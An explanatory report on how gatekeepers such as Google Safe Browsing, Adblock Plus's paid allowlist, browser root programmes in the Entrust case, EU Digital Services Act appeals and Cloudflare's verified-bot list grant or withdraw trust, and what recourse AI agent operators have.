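Google's help page says a review can take from a few days to a few weeks, but *Request a review*, Google's guide for developers on web.dev, gives about a day for phishing and a few days for malware. Browsers drop the warning within 72 hours after Google finds the site clean.

The procedure is designed for sites that had something wrong with them. An owner with nothing to fix must still fill in a request meant for describing repairs, although Google has a separate form for reporting an incorrect phishing warning.

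In October 2025, the red warning began appearing on all the immich.cloud sites of the project behind Immich, a free program for storing photos on one's own server (Rasmussen, 2025, *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*). In Search Console, Google claimed that some pages were designed to trick users into installing unwanted software or revealing personal information. The listed pages were test versions of Immich that the developers create automatically to check proposed changes. Warnings about those pages affected the whole domain, including the team's internal tools.

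The team waited a few days before realising that the warning would not disappear by itself. It then asked for a review, explaining that the sites were its own and impersonated nobody. Google accepted this within a day or two, but flagged the entire domain again when the team created another test site. Rasmussen's best guess is that Google had found the new address on GitHub, where the developers share their code.

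Google had corrected the listing but not whatever caused it, so the team had to rearrange its sites to avoid being flagged again, even though it had done nothing wrong. It planned to move its test sites to a separate domain, immich.build, to protect its other sites. An update to It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* confirms that the team had to move away from its .cloud addresses.

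Immich may have been flagged because self-hosted programs show the same login page at many unrelated addresses, as phishing sites do. It's FOSS lists Jellyfin, YunoHost and Nextcloud among the other open-source projects that have had this problem. This explanation is simpler than the motive Enigma attributes to Malwarebytes, which is to hurt a competitor. Immich does compete with Google Photos, but nothing in Rasmussen's account suggests that this was why it was flagged.

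A second warning can also make an appeal harder. Google classes sites that repeatedly switch between safe and unsafe behaviour as repeat offenders and doesn't let their owners request another review for 30 days. The rule targets sites that behave well just long enough to pass a review, and 9to5Google reports that it exempts hacked sites. But a harmless site that Google flags, clears and flags again has a record much like those of the sites the rule targets. Rasmussen doesn't report that Google applied the rule to Immich.

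Other companies can make the mistake worse by treating Google's list as proof. A forum post, *Registries blocking domains on Google's Safe Browsing blacklist*, describes a domain registry that suspended a domain because Google had listed it. The registry wanted Google to clear the domain before it lifted the suspension, but Google would not accept an appeal until the owner proved control of the domain, which required a working domain. A registry of AI agents that automatically revoked an entry because of a trust score issued by someone else could trap an operator in the same way.

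### Paying to be an acceptable ad

Adblock Plus is a free browser extension that hides ads by matching them against public filter lists. In December 2011 its developer, Eyeo, added an allowlist called Acceptable Ads, which is on by default. Eyeo argued that most of its users disliked intrusive ads but did not object to all ads, and cited a survey in which only a quarter were strictly against advertising.

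The main criteria for desktop computers are that ads:

- must not interrupt the main text;
- must carry a label such as "advertisement";
- must take up no more than 15% of the screen visible when the page opens, or 25% further down;
- must not use animation, pop-ups or sound that starts by itself.

On a visible area of 1,000 by 800 pixels, a standard banner of 728 by 90 pixels takes up about 8% and a box of 300 by 250 about 9%. Either alone would meet the 15% limit, but both together would exceed it.

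Rules this specific are much easier to apply and contest than the label "potentially unwanted". But companies that gain more than ten million extra ad views a month from the allowlist must pay Eyeo as well as follow the rules. The fee is usually 30% of the extra revenue. Eyeo says about 90% of participants pay nothing. The *Financial Times* reported in 2015 that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the advertising company Taboola had all paid. How much each paid is not public.

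Eyeo originally set the criteria itself. In 2017 it handed them to an Acceptable Ads Committee, which includes representatives of users, the advertising industry and outside experts. Eyeo still runs the allowlist and collects the fees. This separation helps, because a company earning 30% of the revenue from extra ads has a reason to loosen the criteria. But a large company's ads stay blocked if it refuses to pay, even if they meet every criterion.

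Critics say Eyeo is charging for relief from a problem it created. In 2016 John Whittingdale, then Britain's culture secretary, compared such practices to a "modern-day protection racket". Eyeo's defenders reply that users install the blocker voluntarily, small sites are listed for free, and the fees pay for running the list.

A publisher can see joining Acceptable Ads as a gain or a loss, depending on the alternative it has in mind. Suppose it could earn $1 million a year from readers who use Adblock Plus if none of its ads were blocked. By joining, it keeps $700,000 after the fee. That is $700,000 more than it would earn if those readers used a blocker with no allowlist, but $300,000 less than it would earn if they had no blocker, so the publisher sees the fee as a charge for access to its own audience.

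### The German ruling of 2018

Axel Springer, publisher of the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, sued Eyeo under Germany's law against unfair competition. In 2016 an appeals court in Cologne held that the ad blocking was lawful but the paid allowlist was not. It found that Eyeo used its power over access to put improper pressure on companies that wanted to advertise.

The German Federal Court of Justice reversed that decision on 19 April 2018 and rejected Springer's claim entirely. It held that offering an ad blocker was not a deliberate attempt to obstruct publishers, because the user decides whether to install it. It also did not find that Eyeo was trying to drive publishers out of business, since Eyeo could earn fees only if their sites kept running. Publishers could also protect themselves by turning away readers who use blockers. Springer had done this with *Bild* in 2015, telling them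 to switch off the blocker or pay for a subscription.

On the fee, the court held that Eyeo was not exploiting its power in a way that significantly restricted companies' ability to make an informed decision. The companies knew the terms and could refuse them. This reasoning is persuasive for a publisher with loyal readers, like *Bild*, but much less so for a small advertising-funded site whose readers will go elsewhere. Many such sites, however, are too small to owe the fee.

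The ruling concerned unfair competition and didn't settle whether Eyeo was abusing a dominant position. In October 2019 the same court's antitrust panel overturned a Munich decision that had favoured Eyeo in another media company's case. It sent the case back for a closer look at whether Eyeo dominated the market for reaching users of its blocker. A gatekeeper with a modest share of the overall market may still be the only way to reach its own users.

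An American court might instead ask whether an ad blocker that charges a fee like Eyeo's actually objects to the ads it blocks. Section 230(c)(2) protects blocking material that a provider or user considers objectionable. If a company's ads meet all the blocker's criteria and the blocker would let them through for 30% of the revenue, it seems to object only to the missing payment. Some users may object to all ads, but they can turn the allowlist off.

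### A competitor's label and a price on entry

A hostile label is likely to damage any one firm more than a paid allowlist does. The publisher in the example above loses $300,000 by paying the fee. A program maker with the same million at stake can't pay to limit the damage, so it could lose the whole million, along with customers who hear that its product is dangerous. The label is also worse for users, because it misinforms them about their own safety, which a blocked ad doesn't do.

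A fee harms more companies than malware labels do, because it applies to every large company that wants to reach the gatekeeper's users, however well the company behaves. Security companies probably flag few competitors' products as malware, if only because doing so is conspicuous and invites lawsuits. Ten companies paying $300,000 each together lose three times as much as one company that loses a million. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily than a new competitor that has just crossed the payment threshold.

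The two practices also call for different remedies. Enigma can try to show that its programs are safe, or that Malwarebytes applied its criteria selectively. A company that refuses Eyeo's fee has no factual mistake to correct, so an appeal would help only if someone could review the price. As with charges for removal from an email blocklist, it matters whether the fee covers the cost of checking or rises with what the other party stands to lose, as a share of revenue clearly does.

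Both problems could arise with AI agents. A company that sells its own shopping agent and also classifies other companies' agents would have the motive that Enigma alleges. A network company that filters agents and sells access to sites could have Eyeo's motive. Cloudflare already combines several of these roles. The worst case would be a gatekeeper that labels an agent abusive because its operator hasn't paid. A gatekeeper that charges for entry should use separate labels for "unsafe" and "unpaid", and show the user which one applies.

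## How browsers decide which certificate authorities to trust

Browser makers also keep allowlists, which name the companies whose website certificates their browsers will accept. They run these lists very differently from Eyeo. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, charges nothing for a place on its list, and browser makers usually explain publicly why they have removed a company. Removal can ruin a company because it can no longer sell certificates that work.

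### Certificates and root stores

When a traveller opens united.com, the browser has to check that it has reached United and not an impostor. It relies on a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser follows a chain of signatures back to a "root" certificate already stored on the device, in a collection called the root store. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) explains that each company maintaining a root store sets its own standards for which authorities to trust. Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Google run the main root stores.

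If the chain doesn't lead to a root in the store, the browser shows a full-page warning, much like the one for sites on Google's Safe Browsing list. Few businesses would pay for a certificate that triggered this warning for their customers, so an authority needs a place in all the main root stores.

Browser makers have good reason to be strict about which authorities they trust, because almost any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any website. An attacker who can't fool the authority United uses can try to fool the weakest one the browser trusts.

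In the summer of 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. The main aim was to spy on Gmail users in Iran, according to *WebPKI and Non-Governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Srivastava and Mueller, 2023). DigiNotar discovered the break-in but didn't tell the browser makers. At the end of August, an Iranian user reported a false Google certificate, and within days Google, Mozilla and Microsoft removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities without a hearing. The company was bankrupt by late September. A hearing would have given the attacker more time, and DigiNotar couldn't say for certain which false certificates existed.

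### What an authority must do to stay on the list

Browser makers move much more slowly when nobody is in immediate danger. Mozilla and Google publish their policies, and both require authorities to follow the Baseline Requirements, a rulebook from an industry group called the CA/Browser Forum. According to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), no single organisation can grant exceptions to these rules, which leaves less room for favouritism. But Google also requires an authority's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of trusting it, a test that gives it wide discretion.

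An applicant enters its documents in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several browser makers share. According to Google Chrome's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025), Google checks that the application is complete, allows a period of public discussion, and then reviews it in detail, including the public comments.

Each authority needs an outside audit every year, with no gaps between audit periods. The authority chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest like the one the Better Business Bureau has when it accredits businesses that pay it. Mozilla can demand a new audit from a different firm. Still, DigiNotar had passed an audit before its breach, and Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) concedes that ordinary audit reports reveal little about what the auditor tested. For audit periods starting in or after July 2027, Mozilla will require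 a second, confidential report describing the tests and their results. CCADB (2026) tells authorities that an adverse audit finding alone is not generally a reason for removal, so they have less to gain from choosing a lenient auditor.

A certificate authority that breaks a rule must report it publicly, even if the breach was harmless. CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026) give it 72 hours to disclose the incident, 14 days to publish a full report on the causes, and seven days to answer each question. Anyone may file a report or ask a question. People who work for certificate authorities may post from accounts that don't identify them, which protects them from the kind of retaliation that silenced eBay's buyers.

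A complaints system this open could attract false accusations, as YouTube's and Google Maps' did, but they would do less damage here because a certificate is a signed file that anyone can inspect. If somebody says a certificate lacks a required field, readers can check the file themselves.

### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's false certificates went undetected for weeks partly because outsiders had no list of what it had issued. The breaches of 2011, which included one at another authority, Comodo, led Google to create a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency, as *F-PKI* (2021) recounts. It works like this:

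1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to a public log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry.
3. The authority includes the timestamp with the certificate. Chrome rejects new certificates that lack timestamps, and Firefox has enforced the system on desktop computers since version 135, according to Mozilla's *dev-security-policy*, its public mailing list.
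4. Website owners, researchers and rival authorities search the logs for certificates that shouldn't exist.

The log's operator can't easily rewrite it. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. Changing an old entry would change the final fingerprint, so anyone who had saved an earlier one could detect the change. Checking that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 fingerprints, because 2 to the power of 30 is slightly over a billion.

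In September 2015 Google learned from the logs that a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. The logs don't prevent bad certificates, and they help only if somebody checks them, but Google didn't have to rely on Symantec to admit the mistake. A public log of decisions about agents could give outsiders a similar check on gatekeepers.

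### How Entrust lost its place

Entrust, an American company that had issued public certificates for over two decades, lost its place as a trusted authority in 2024 over mistakes that were minor at first. In March, Ryan Dickson, who worked on Chrome's root programme, told the company that some of its certificates lacked a required link to the document describing its practices. The company's first incident report, Paul van Brouwershaven's *Entrust* (2024), notes that Dickson wrote in a personal capacity.

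Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) records that the fault affected about 26,668 certificates. The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke them. At first, Entrust kept issuing faulty certificates and declined to revoke any. It argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing link did not affect security, and that revocation would hurt its customers. It also proposed changing the rule. After outsiders objected, it agreed to revoke the certificates, but by 1 May it had revoked only 14,736, or 55%. It had also revoked 26% of the 1,176 certificates it had issued with a different fault.

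When a commenter asked for a discussion about removing Entrust, Mozilla called for "a balanced approach" and said the company had been responsive. In May, as incidents accumulated, Mozilla published a list of Entrust's failures and asked for a full report by 7 June. Mozilla wrote that the incidents had been relatively minor at first, but that Entrust's poor response had made them substantially worse. Entrust had made similar mistakes in 2020 and had promised then to meet revocation deadlines in future.

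Entrust submitted its report on the due date, and readers of Mozilla's mailing list criticized it in detail. One compared it with seven promises Entrust had made in 2020 and found that Entrust was repeating some of them almost unchanged. Others complained that Entrust charged customers extra for automated tools that would have made it easier to replace certificates quickly.

On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited a six-year pattern of compliance failures and unmet commitments, but didn't discuss any particular incident. Entrust's chief executive replied four days later in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024). He said that the company had misinterpreted the rules and made further errors while trying to fix the problem, but that these errors were not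 security-related. He also admitted that Entrust had given customers extensions that the rules didn't allow, described changes to its compliance team and asked for patience.

Mozilla announced its own decision on 31 July. Wilson (2024) explained in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from the ones it had broken.

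Entrust got far more due process than Table Steaks, the restaurant whose card terminal stopped working without warning. Entrust had a public list of the charges against it and a month to answer them, and Mozilla gave reasons specific enough for outsiders to check. Google's reasons were too vague to check, and it acted 20 days after Entrust submitted its report, while Mozilla was still considering the report. Google's decision also mattered more to Entrust's sales, because Chrome has by far the most users.

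Revocation deadlines exist for emergencies like DigiNotar's, and an authority that can't replace harmless certificates on time may also be late with dangerous ones. This helps justify a penalty that may look excessive for a missing link. Entrust had also known since 2020 that the browser makers cared about meeting these deadlines.

### Protecting the websites

Entrust's customers had done nothing wrong, so the browser makers used staged distrust, which rejects only certificates issued after a cut-off date. DigiCert's *The Entrust Distrust* lists the cut-off dates as 11 November 2024 for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Firefox. Older certificates kept working until they expired. Because a certificate could last up to 398 days, a site that renewed on Chrome's cut-off date could have kept using Entrust until mid-December 2025, more than 17 months after Google's announcement.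 Businesses could also choose to keep trusting Entrust on their own computers.

The method was less reliable outside browsers, because many other programs use copies of Mozilla's root store in a format with no standard place for the cut-off date. Ayer warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that most of these programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject both new and old ones. A gatekeeper that copies someone else's list of AI agents could likewise lose the conditions attached to an entry.

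Ayer also pointed out that Firefox relied on the issue date in the certificate, which the authority sets and could falsify. Chrome uses the timestamp from the public log, which an authority can't backdate on its own.

Entrust first tried to stay in the business by partnering with another authority, SSL.com. Entrust would check applicants, and SSL.com would issue the certificates and take responsibility for them. Mozilla supported this plan. But in January 2025, seven months after Google's announcement, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor. Entrust (2025) presented the sale as a chance to focus on other products and didn't mention the browsers. Sectigo (2025) reported in September that it had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system.

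### Where the model falls short

The browser makers provide notice and a chance to answer, but they aren't neutral. Unmitigated Risk's *Why We Trust WebPKI Root Certificate Authorities* describes root programmes as both regulators and judges. An authority can appeal against a decision by Mozilla's certificate team only to another Mozilla committee, and Google's policy describes no appeal. Both companies reserve the right to remove an authority at their sole discretion, and neither has to explain a refusal to admit one. Mozilla does promise to make it public when it removes an authority for breaking its policy. Entrust therefore got a reasoned decision mainly because Mozilla chose to give one.

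Google also runs a certificate authority, Google Trust Services, so it has a possible commercial motive for removing others. It announced that business in January 2017 and proposed phasing out trust in Symantec's certificates two months later. Mozilla, which doesn't sell certificates, also acted against Symantec, as SecurityWeek reported, and later against Entrust. That makes a commercial explanation less likely, although Mozilla earns most of its income from a search deal with Google. The public incident reports are a better safeguard, because outsiders can use them to check whether an authority with a similar record stayed trusted.

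The European Union has tried to limit browser makers' discretion with a 2024 law that requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from providers approved by member states. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) describes the objection that Mozilla's own requirements are more rigorous and more open to public oversight than the EU's. A browser maker can still take precautions if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, but it must notify a public supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its approved status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions. This gives certificate authorities something close to an independent appeal, but a supervisor could side with a careless certificate authority from its own country, putting users in other countries at risk.

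The process also depends on having few requests to review. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 30 inclusion requests in March 2026, with only one in public discussion. If each took 40 hours of staff time, Mozilla would need 1,200 hours. Reviewing a million AI agents in the same way would take 40 million hours, or about 20,000 people working full-time for a year.

Browser makers review certificate authorities rather than individual websites, and the authorities then issue certificates to many millions of sites. A gatekeeper could similarly reserve the full public process for the largest operators and any bodies that certify agents, because each of those decisions would affect many users. Certifying an agent's good behaviour would be harder than certifying a website. A basic website certificate, like a verified email domain, doesn't prove good conduct, but an agent's certifier would have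 to judge what the agent does on other people's websites, and the evidence for that is usually in private logs.

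## Appeals against platform decisions in the European Union

Unlike Entrust, a person in the European Union whose post Facebook deletes has a legal right to be told why, to complain to Facebook and to seek an outside review. These rights come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024. Legislators wrote it with posts, product listings and accounts in mind, so the people behind an AI agent can use it only in some situations.

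### From a statement of reasons to an outside review

1. The service must explain its decision. Article 17 requires a statement of reasons that gives the facts and the rule behind the restriction, discloses any use of automation and lists the ways to appeal.
2. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not decide a complaint by automated means alone.
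3. The user can take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21, with or without complaining to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies. Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, a page from the Irish media regulator, lists independence from both platforms and users among the conditions. The outcome doesn't bind the platform, though it must engage in good faith, and the user can still go to court.
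4. If someone frequently files manifestly unfounded complaints, Article 23 requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period.

People who report somebody else's content can also use Articles 20 and 21 if the platform leaves the content up.

Article 23 handles bulk complaints better than the American credit bureaus' blanket approach does, because it requires a platform to judge each complainant separately, by the number of unfounded complaints and their share of the total. Under that test, an agent would fail for contesting everything but not for filing a hundred sound appeals.

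The duties depend on the type of service:

| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| A contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools (Article 12) | All intermediary services, including network companies |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services, which store information for their users, whatever their size |
| Internal complaints, outside review and limits on abuse (Articles 20, 21 and 23) | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, except small firms |

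Online platforms include social networks, marketplaces and app stores. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the very large ones, which reach 10% of the EU population each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). National authorities supervise the rest.

### Billions of decisions, millions of appeals

Online platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026 it showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. Most of the 3.8 billion decisions had little to do with anyone's speech or account. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, which regroups the data by platform, attributes most of the volume to a few marketplaces. Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings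 a month.

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). It also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, and 1% concerned content reported as illegal. A platform's ban on AI agents would normally be part of its terms.

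The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other platforms. It received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2025) and 43,000 in the year to September 2026 (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). About 19,600 of the 43,000 at first seemed eligible, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). In the nearly 5,000 decisions where reviewers could inspect the content, they overturned the platform 74% of the time.

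### Why a 74% overturn rate is not a 74% error rate

People are much more likely to appeal a decision when it is wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, and 2% of the removals, or 20,000, are mistakes. If people appeal 5% of the mistaken removals and 0.1% of the correct ones, the reviewer receives 1,000 valid appeals and 980 invalid ones. A reviewer who makes no errors will overturn 51% of the appealed decisions, even though 98% of all the removals were correct.

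In general, the odds that an appealed decision is wrong equal the odds that any decision is wrong, multiplied by how many times more likely people are to appeal a wrong decision than a correct one. In the example, that is 1 to 49 multiplied by 50, or roughly even.

According to the Commission's figures, platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions over two years. If they made 3.8 billion decisions every six months during that time, they reversed about 0.3% of them. The true error rate is probably higher, because many people whose post or listing was wrongly removed never complain, but appeals alone can't show how much higher.

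Platforms push the overturn rate up further when they don't take part. If a platform hasn't supplied the disputed content within 30 days, the Dublin body may decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) breaks down its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 |
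| Overturned by default | 7,378 |

The overturn rate is 59% excluding the defaults and 88% including them. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports a similar gap at User Rights, the Berlin body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed on substance.

Even the 59% combines opposite mistakes, because most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted content taken down:

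| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Only the last two rows are relevant to false positives. A suspended account is the closest equivalent to a refused agent, and in suspension disputes reviewers agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time. But they saw evidence in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes. Platforms chose which cases to document and may have favoured those they expected to win.

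### Winning without getting the account back

A default decision often has no practical effect for the user. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The other users could expect a decision in their favour, but the Centre says it hears every week from people frustrated with the process. In the year to September 2026, Google supplied only two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested.

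Nobody has complete figures on compliance, because platforms don't consistently report how they respond to decisions. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech reported by three civil society groups, 68% of which went against the platform. The Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

User Rights tracks compliance more closely. According to Eder and colleagues, platforms handled the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases, including nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures slightly overstate compliance because they include cases the platform won, where it had nothing to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. The companies may attract different kinds of dispute, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless some are also less willing to comply.

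The process works best when it prompts a platform to reconsider its decision. More than a third of User Rights' completed cases ended because the platform did so at the start, before User Rights had to rule. The share was over half at one platform and only about 2% at another.

The European Commission has begun to press for improvements. Its *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, commissioned from outside experts and published on 13 November 2026, concludes that the system is working and developing but depends on better cooperation. On 30 November the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta also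 promised changes to its internal complaints system, but Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, points out that unjustified account suspensions remain an unsolved problem.

### Who pays for an appeal

All eleven certified bodies are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well. They are affiliated with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group for the platforms that pay these fees.

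Their best evidence is a laboratory experiment that influenced the Act. In 2018 and 2019 Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had participants play a game modelled on content moderation, and found that the chance of an outside review made the platform's decisions more accurate. But complainants in the game paid a noticeable fee, which they got back only if they won, and the platform had to follow the result. The final Act made the results non-binding and let dispute bodies charge users a nominal fee or nothing. Users can choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges loses cases to one that doesn't. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026.

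The experiment therefore can't show that the present system improves platforms' decisions. It supports charging a refundable fee, which would matter more once agents write appeals, because the fee might then be the only real cost of filing one. But a fee would also deter some people with good cases, and platforms that ignore the results of appeals have little reason to complain about how many are filed.

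### Reasons owed to business users

Since July 2020, the Platform-to-Business Regulation has given separate rights to firms that sell to consumers through marketplaces, app stores and similar services. When such a service restricts or suspends a seller, it must state its reasons, including the specific facts, by the time the decision takes effect. If it ends its service to the seller, it must normally give the reasons 30 days ahead. It can act faster if the law requires it or the seller has repeatedly broken its terms. All services except small ones must also run a free complaints system and name mediators.

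The restaurant Table Steaks would have benefited from a rule like this, although card processing is not the kind of service the Regulation covers.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the Regulation as part of a package to simplify EU digital law, because it considered that newer laws cover most of the same matters. The proposal would keep the duties to give reasons and handle complaints until the end of 2032, because other laws refer to them. The European Parliament and the member states must approve it.

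The newer laws leave a gap. The Regulation requires a platform to give reasons for a suspension whatever the seller did wrong, including using a forbidden tool, but the Digital Services Act covers a narrower set of grounds.

### Can anyone appeal when a site refuses an agent?

The Act protects any "recipient" of a service, whether a person or a company, so it doesn't exclude operators that are companies, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does. The main obstacle is that Articles 17, 20 and 21 apply only when a platform bases its refusal on "information provided by the recipients", such as a post or a listing.

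Platforms have used this limit to reject thousands of disputes, saying they acted on a user's behaviour, according to the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from an association of dispute bodies. The bodies reply that behaviour counts if it consists of sharing information, and that a platform claiming otherwise must give evidence about the particular case. But they accept that some refusals fall outside the Act, such as those involving third-party tools that get around a platform's security, or logins from "blocked devices or flagged infrastructure". An agent that browses from a rented server could easily fit the second description.

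On this reading, the results would be:

| Refusal | The agent's user | The agent's operator |
|---|---|---|
| A platform removes a post the agent published from the user's account | Can appeal | Can't appeal |
| A platform suspends the user's account for logging in through an agent | Probably can't appeal | Can't appeal |
| A marketplace suspends a seller for letting an agent run its shop | Gets reasons and a complaint under the Platform-to-Business Regulation | Gets nothing |
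| An app store removes the agent's app over its content | Can't appeal | Can appeal, and gets reasons under both laws |
| An airline's own website turns the agent away | Can't appeal | Can't appeal |
| A network company blocks the agent on a site's behalf | Can't appeal | Can't appeal |

A platform has some control over which row applies. If it tells a user that the agent's messages were spam, it has objected to information and must offer an appeal, but it probably doesn't have to offer one if it blocks the same agent for logging in from a data centre. The bodies' demand for evidence would limit this kind of relabelling, but their paper is a request to regulators for guidance and has no legal force.

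The Act does not help the traveller trying to book a flight. An airline selling its own seats doesn't publish other people's information, so its website is not an online platform. Booking.com is a very large online platform, but blocking the traveller's agent would not remove anything the traveller had posted.

A network company such as Cloudflare mostly carries traffic and stores temporary copies of pages, and those activities don't trigger Article 17. If it hosts a customer's content and restricts it, it must give the customer reasons, but it doesn't have to give any to a visitor it blocks from reading that content. The traveller might try the contact point that Article 12 requires, but it is unclear whether a blocked visitor counts as a recipient of the network company's service, because the site bought the filtering. Article 12 also doesn't give anyone a right to a decision.

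Being regulated under the Act doesn't give an operator a right of access either. Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. The designation gives OpenAI duties towards ChatGPT's users, but it doesn't give OpenAI's agents a right to enter other companies' websites. An operator shut out by a dominant platform would have to turn to competition law.

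## Cloudflare's list of verified bots and agents

EU law gives an operator no appeal when a network company blocks its agent on a website's behalf, so the operator has only the recourse the company chooses to offer. Cloudflare's choices matter a great deal because so many sites rely on it. It gives "Verified" status to some of the bots and agents in its BotBase directory. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, says that Cloudflare blocks bots without that status by default.

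### How an agent proves who it is

Websites have long recognised bots by IP address and by user agent, a name sent with each request. Cloudflare considers the name unreliable because anyone can copy it. IP addresses are harder to fake, but they have the same faults here as on email blocklists.

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, uses cryptographic signatures instead. sysdesign-wiki outlines the setup, which works roughly like this:

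1. The operator generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which can only check them.
2. It puts the public key in a directory on its own website and registers the directory's address with Cloudflare.
3. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers parts of the request, such as the name of the site it is going to, and expires after a short time.
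4. Cloudflare fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone else signed the request or changed the signed parts on the way.

The private key never leaves the operator's systems, so a site that receives a signed request can't use it to impersonate the agent elsewhere, as it could with a password. An operator that loses control of a key can publish a new one in the same directory.

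A valid signature, like a verified email domain, doesn't prove good conduct. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) compares the signature to a driver's licence, which shows that someone passed a test but not "whether they'll drive responsibly in the future", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*. A missing signature doesn't prove much either, since a small developer may never have set one up.

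The signature also identifies the agent service, not the person using it. If a thousand people send agents through one service, all their requests carry the same signature.

### Getting onto the list and off it

Cloudflare's current policy, *Verified bots*, requires a bot to identify itself honestly, by a signature or one of the older methods, and not to abuse its access. To meet the second requirement, the bot must obey robots.txt, the file where a site's owner states which pages bots may visit, and keep its request rate reasonable. It also can't qualify if Cloudflare has seen it attack sites or evade their owners' preferences.

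The policy labels each bot "direct" or "intermediary". A search engine's crawler is direct because one company sends all its requests. Most consumer agents are intermediaries, since each user decides what the agent does. A site may trust an intermediary's operator without trusting all its users, so Cloudflare is experimenting with a note on each request that names the party behind it. Lee and Becker concede that this kind of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

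To apply, an operator fills in a form describing what its bot does, how it uses the content it reads, who runs it and how it proves its identity. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* reports that the number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023. In August 2026, Cloudflare automated most of the review. The software checks whether the bot is already listed, whether its name is distinctive enough and whether its proof of identity works. Bots that pass can enter the directory at once, and staff review the rest. These checks suit the honesty test, but Cloudflare can judge conduct only by observing the bot on real websites.

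Cloudflare's documents are inconsistent about whether rejected applicants get a reason. Laxman wrote that the dashboard would explain each rejection and list steps to fix the problem. The policy states that the dashboard "does not show the rejection reason" and refers applicants to Cloudflare's support staff. One of the two may be out of date. An operator can correct its entry and resubmit it, but the policy describes no appeal against a rejection or removal.

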